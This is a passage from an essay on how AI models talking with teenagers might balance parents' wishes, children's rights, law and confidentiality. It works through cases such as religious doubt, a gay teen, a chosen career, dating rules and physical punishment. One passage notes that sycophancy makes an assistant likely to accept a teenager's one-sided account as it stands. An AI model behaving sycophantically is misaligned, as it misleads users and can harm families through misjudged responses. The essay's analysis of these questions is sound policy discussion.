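- Article 29 says that education should develop respect for her parents, for her own cultural identity, language and values, and for the values of both the country she lives in and the one she may come from.

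*The principle of evolving capacities under the UN Convention* describes article 5 as a somewhat radical departure from an older view in which parents held the rights and the child passively received care. The treaty attaches no ages to the principle, although *Article 5*, a guide from the children's rights organisation CRIN, advises states to consider it when they set minimum ages. The Convention binds governments, not companies, and does not rank the claims of child, family and culture. Still, an assistant that deferred to a 17-year-old's parents as much as to a 7-year-old's would fit badly with the principle.

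American law favours parents more, at least against the government. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the dispute was over storybooks with gay and transgender characters, which schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced for young children. The school board at first let parents take their children out of these lessons. When it stopped, Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to order the board to notify them in advance and excuse their children while the case continued.

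The majority asked whether the teaching posed "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs parents wanted to pass on. The answer depends partly on the children's age and on whether teachers present the material neutrally or pressure pupils to conform. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling had no clear limit, because countless everyday events at school might conflict with some parent's beliefs.

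*Mahmoud* does not bind private companies, and nobody compels teenagers to consult an assistant, but one concern raised in the case also applies to assistants. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the majority, objected that the board had integrated the books into ordinary English lessons instead of confining them to a separate unit that parents could avoid. Parents would find an assistant's leaning even harder to avoid, because it could turn up in answers about homework, birthdays or bus fares.

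### Four possible rules

A developer could turn these arguments into several different rules:

- *Follow the parents*: parents state their wishes in the settings of a linked account, and the assistant keeps to them.
- *Stay neutral*: the assistant describes the main views on a question and recommends none.
- *Help the teenager reason*: the assistant asks what she thinks and why, and presents her family's view in a form her parents would recognise.
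- *Limits above a floor*: parents can restrict subjects and kinds of advice, but cannot switch off help in danger or accurate information.

Following the parents fits Galston's argument best. In practice, parents may disagree with each other, and few would think to write a rule about a quarrel before it happens.

Neutrality is difficult because people disagree about what is neutral. Montgomery County suggested that if a child said her religion forbids being gay, the teacher could reply that not everyone believes this and that people can respect each other anyway. The dissenting justices saw the guidance as encouraging tolerance, while the majority thought it told teachers to reinforce one side.

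Helping a teenager reason favours independent thinking, so parents who value obedience might object when an assistant asks, "What do you think?" Swift faces the same objection and admits that his view is not neutral between religions. Parents can at least see their own reasons in the answer, which they could not if the assistant only gave its verdict.

It is hard to decide how high a floor should be. An assistant can accurately tell a girl that many 15-year-olds are allowed to choose their friends, but if she is in the middle of a quarrel, she will probably read it as an argument.

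### Hearing one side

Whatever rule an assistant follows about deferring to family, it knows only what the teenager types. "They never let me out" could describe a ten o'clock curfew or a locked door. A teacher who heard a girl say this could look at her face, draw on what they knew of her family, or ring her mother. The assistant can do none of these things, and sycophancy makes it likely to accept her account as it stands.

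The assistant can ask the teenager what her mother would say happened, and choose replies that do little harm if her account is wrong. Suppose 1,000 teenagers write that their parents are cruel, and 50 of them are in danger. A warning system that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 45 + 95 = 140 teenagers, about a third of them correctly. Reporting all 140 families to the authorities could seriously harm 95 of them, but ignoring the warnings would leave 45 teenagers in danger without help. Asking all 140 whether they feel safe tonight, and giving them a helpline number, would do the 95 very little harm.

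### Doubt about the family's religion

A boy from a devout family writes to an assistant that he has stopped believing and is afraid to tell his parents, who expect him at worship every week. If they have told the assistant not to discuss other beliefs, following that instruction means sending him back to them. Article 14 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child allows his parents to direct him, but it is hard to see how refusing to discuss the subject gives him any direction.

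If a teenager doubts his parents' faith, a neutral answer would tell him what believers and atheists say about doubt. That is useful, but his parents would see it as treating their faith as one option among many. To help him reason, the assistant would ask what set off the doubt, since a grandfather's death and a biology lesson call for different conversations. It would also tell him that many believers, probably including some in his own tradition, regard doubt as part of faith. Developers may have to train models deliberately to do this, because models tend to leave religion out of their advice.

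The assistant could treat attending worship and sharing the faith as separate questions. A 13-year-old may have a duty to attend with his parents even if he has no duty to agree with them. Swift is less sympathetic to parents and doubts that introducing a child to their faith can justify years of weekly attendance.

Religious teenagers may be especially ready to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* and found that the more religious ones sought moral advice from chatbots more often. This seemed to be mainly because they sought moral advice more from all kinds of sources. If the same is true of teenagers, the boy may also be asking an uncle or a youth leader.

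### A gay teenager in a disapproving home

A 14-year-old boy writes that he thinks he is gay and that his parents call it a sin. He asks whether something is wrong with him.

Following his parents could mean telling him that there is. Galston's own limit, that each child is a separate person, counts against this. Swift adds that children who know their parents regard homosexuality as wicked may find it harder to live a life that is right for them. Neutrality is also a poor approach, because listing both sides would leave open a question that medicine has settled. Doctors do not consider being gay an illness, and attempts to change a person's orientation do not work and can cause serious harm. Both facts are part of the minimum of accurate information he should get, whatever limits his parents set.

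The assistant should be careful here even with the rule about presenting the family's view fairly. The boy has already heard the case against him, and hearing it again in its most persuasive form could hurt him. The assistant should explain his parents' beliefs when that helps him, for example to guess how his father might react or to learn that believers in his own faith disagree.

Developers' general advice to turn to trusted adults assumes that the adults at home are safe. If a teenager's home may be unsafe, the assistant should not press him to confide in his parents, but it could help him think of another adult, such as an aunt or a teacher. It also should not predict that his parents will reject him. Some parents who disapprove will still protect their son, and he may know more about how his parents would react than he says in his first message.

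### A career the parents have chosen

A girl's parents want her to become a doctor, but she wants to make furniture. Nobody is in danger, so this case tests deference more directly. Her parents may have borrowed money for her education, or may expect to live on her income when they are old. Many people would say she has an obligation to them as a result, while others would say that parents who take such risks should bear any loss themselves.

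A developer that let parents limit career advice would have to decide whether parents could stop the assistant from describing apprenticeships to their daughter. Feinberg's argument implies that they should not be allowed to, because she cannot choose a future she has never heard of. A neutral comparison of pay and training would give her the facts but might leave out what she owes her family, and asking only what would make her happy would certainly leave that out.

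To help her reason, the assistant would raise her obligation to her family, even if it would not otherwise have given that obligation much weight. It could then suggest that she find out what her parents are worried about. If they are afraid she will be poor, she can show them what furniture makers earn. If they have promised her grandfather a doctor in the family, she needs to talk with them about that promise instead.

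### An immigrant family's rules on dating

A 15-year-old girl's parents grew up in another country and do not let her date, although most of her classmates date. The case for deferring to her community is strongest in a situation like this, and under article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, education should foster respect for the values of both countries. Her parents may see dating as a matter of safety or custom, while she sees it as a personal matter.

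An assistant could easily defer to the wrong rule if it infers what a teenage girl's parents think about dating from the country she names. It should ask what their rule is and what she thinks it is for. Her parents may want to protect her from being used, or they may see marriage as joining two families, which makes a casual boyfriend a more serious matter to them than to her friends.

Following the parents' wishes would work fairly well in an ordinary case, since families everywhere have rules about dating. It would fail if they had threatened the girl or were arranging a marriage she did not want. A neutral account of how customs vary would inform her, but could suggest that her parents will grow out of their view. If parents could set limits as long as teenagers still got some essential information, they might be able to block tips on flirting but not information about consent and pregnancy.

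If a 15-year-old girl asks for help inventing a study group so that she can meet a boy, the assistant can decline without deferring to anyone's culture, because it might refuse to write a cover story for a 15-year-old from any background.

### Physical punishment

A boy might tell a chat assistant that his father hit him with a belt last night. Whether that was legal may depend on where he lives. More than 60 countries have banned all physical punishment of children, starting with Sweden in 1979, but American law still allows parents to use force it considers reasonable. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires countries that have ratified it to protect children from physical violence by their parents.

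The assistant cannot let parents decide what it says here, because the boy may be afraid of the person who controls the settings. Galston would not defend their authority either, since he allows states to restrict liberty to prevent the great evils of human life. A neutral discussion of whether parents should hit their children would waste time. The assistant should first find out whether he is hurt and whether he feels safe at home, then tell him how to reach a helpline. It should also warn him, before he decides whom to tell, that a teacher may have to report what he says.

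Some reports are less clear. A girl might mention that her mother once slapped her hand when she was six. Calling that abuse could frighten her and make her trust her mother less. An assistant can say that many people think parents should never hit children, and ask whether anything like the slap happens now.

### How the answers should change with age

Deferring to parents works best when they are kind and the dispute is ordinary, and worst when a teenager most needs help. Staying neutral works well for factual questions but does little to help a frightened teenager. Across the five cases, the most defensible approach is to help the teenager reason, while keeping basic safety protections and accurate information that nobody can switch off. Parents could still set limits that don't override these, and those limits should loosen as she gets older. The assistant would treat her family's norms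 as reasons for her to consider, with more weight at 13 than at 17, but not as orders it must enforce.

| Case | At 13 | At 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious doubt | Suggest he keeps going to worship while he reads and asks questions | Help him decide whether to go on attending, and how to tell his parents |
| Gay teenager | Give the facts, help him find a safe adult and tell him there is no hurry | Give the same facts, and help him plan for money and housing in case his parents reject him |
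| Career | Suggest school subjects that keep both careers possible | Compare real courses and apprenticeships, and treat the decision as hers |
| Dating | Explain the rule and normally support it | Help her propose a compromise, such as inviting the boy home |
| Physical punishment | Urge him to tell a safe adult today | Do the same, and explain what help he can seek for himself |

The weight an assistant gives parents' wishes should depend a good deal on the teenager's age, but its approach to safety and facts should barely change. Age is only a rough guide, since some 13-year-olds have better judgment than some 17-year-olds, and the assistant may be wrong about the user's age.

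### Who else gets to know

Teenagers say less if they expect their parents to find out. In 1997 the physician Carol Ford and her colleagues published an experiment in which 562 Californian high-school pupils listened to a recorded doctor's visit. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality. The promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as sex, drugs and low mood, from 39% to about 47%, and the share willing to return for future care from 53% to 67%.

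Doctors usually have to make exceptions to confidentiality in cases of danger, so some pupils heard a promise that included those exceptions. Of these pupils, 62% said they would return, compared with 72% of those who heard an unconditional promise. Being honest about the limits therefore made pupils less willing to return, but reduced their willingness less than making no promise did. The pupils were imagining a visit and may have behaved differently in a real one.

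A 2002 study by the psychologist Diane Reddy and her colleagues asked 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections, but almost none said they would stop having sex. Requiring clinics to tell parents might therefore have put the girls at greater risk without their parents learning any more than before.

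An assistant cannot honestly promise a teenager even as much confidentiality as a doctor can, because the company that runs it stores the conversation, may review it and may alert a parent in an emergency. The assistant should tell her this when she starts to confide something serious, before she types anything she would want to take back.

Parents have a strong argument for being told, because they cannot help with a problem they know nothing about. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026) concerned California policies that kept schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. One couple learned of their daughter's transition only after she had attempted suicide. In an interim ruling, the Court sided with parents who objected, finding that the policies probably violated their rights. It suggested that the state could still withhold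 the information from parents who would commit abuse.

That exception is hard to apply. Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, asks who decides which parents are abusive, and whether a child's own fear is enough or a reasonable outsider would have to share it. School staff at least know the family. An assistant has only the teenager's account, so it can hardly judge whether a reasonable outsider would share her fear. The schools in *Mirabelli* also took part in students' transitions by using new names and pronouns, rather than only listening.

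One of the two possible mistakes is also harder to reverse. If the assistant keeps the gay teenager's secret and his parents would have been kind, he can still tell them next month, but if it tells them and they throw him out, the disclosure can't be undone. This favours confidentiality unless someone's life or safety is at serious risk, in which case the company should tell the teenager before it tells anyone else. In the case of the belt, an alert to the linked parent might go to the father, so the company would need another adult or a crisis service to contact.

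Parents could be told how the assistant approaches these cases without seeing their child's conversations. In *Mahmoud* the parents won advance notice of which books a teacher would read, not a record of what their children said about the books. A developer could publish the answers its assistant typically gives to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old in cases like these five, and show them to both parent and teenager when they link their accounts. The girl's mother could then read what the assistant tells 15-year-olds about friends their parents dislike, and explain to her daughter why she disagrees.
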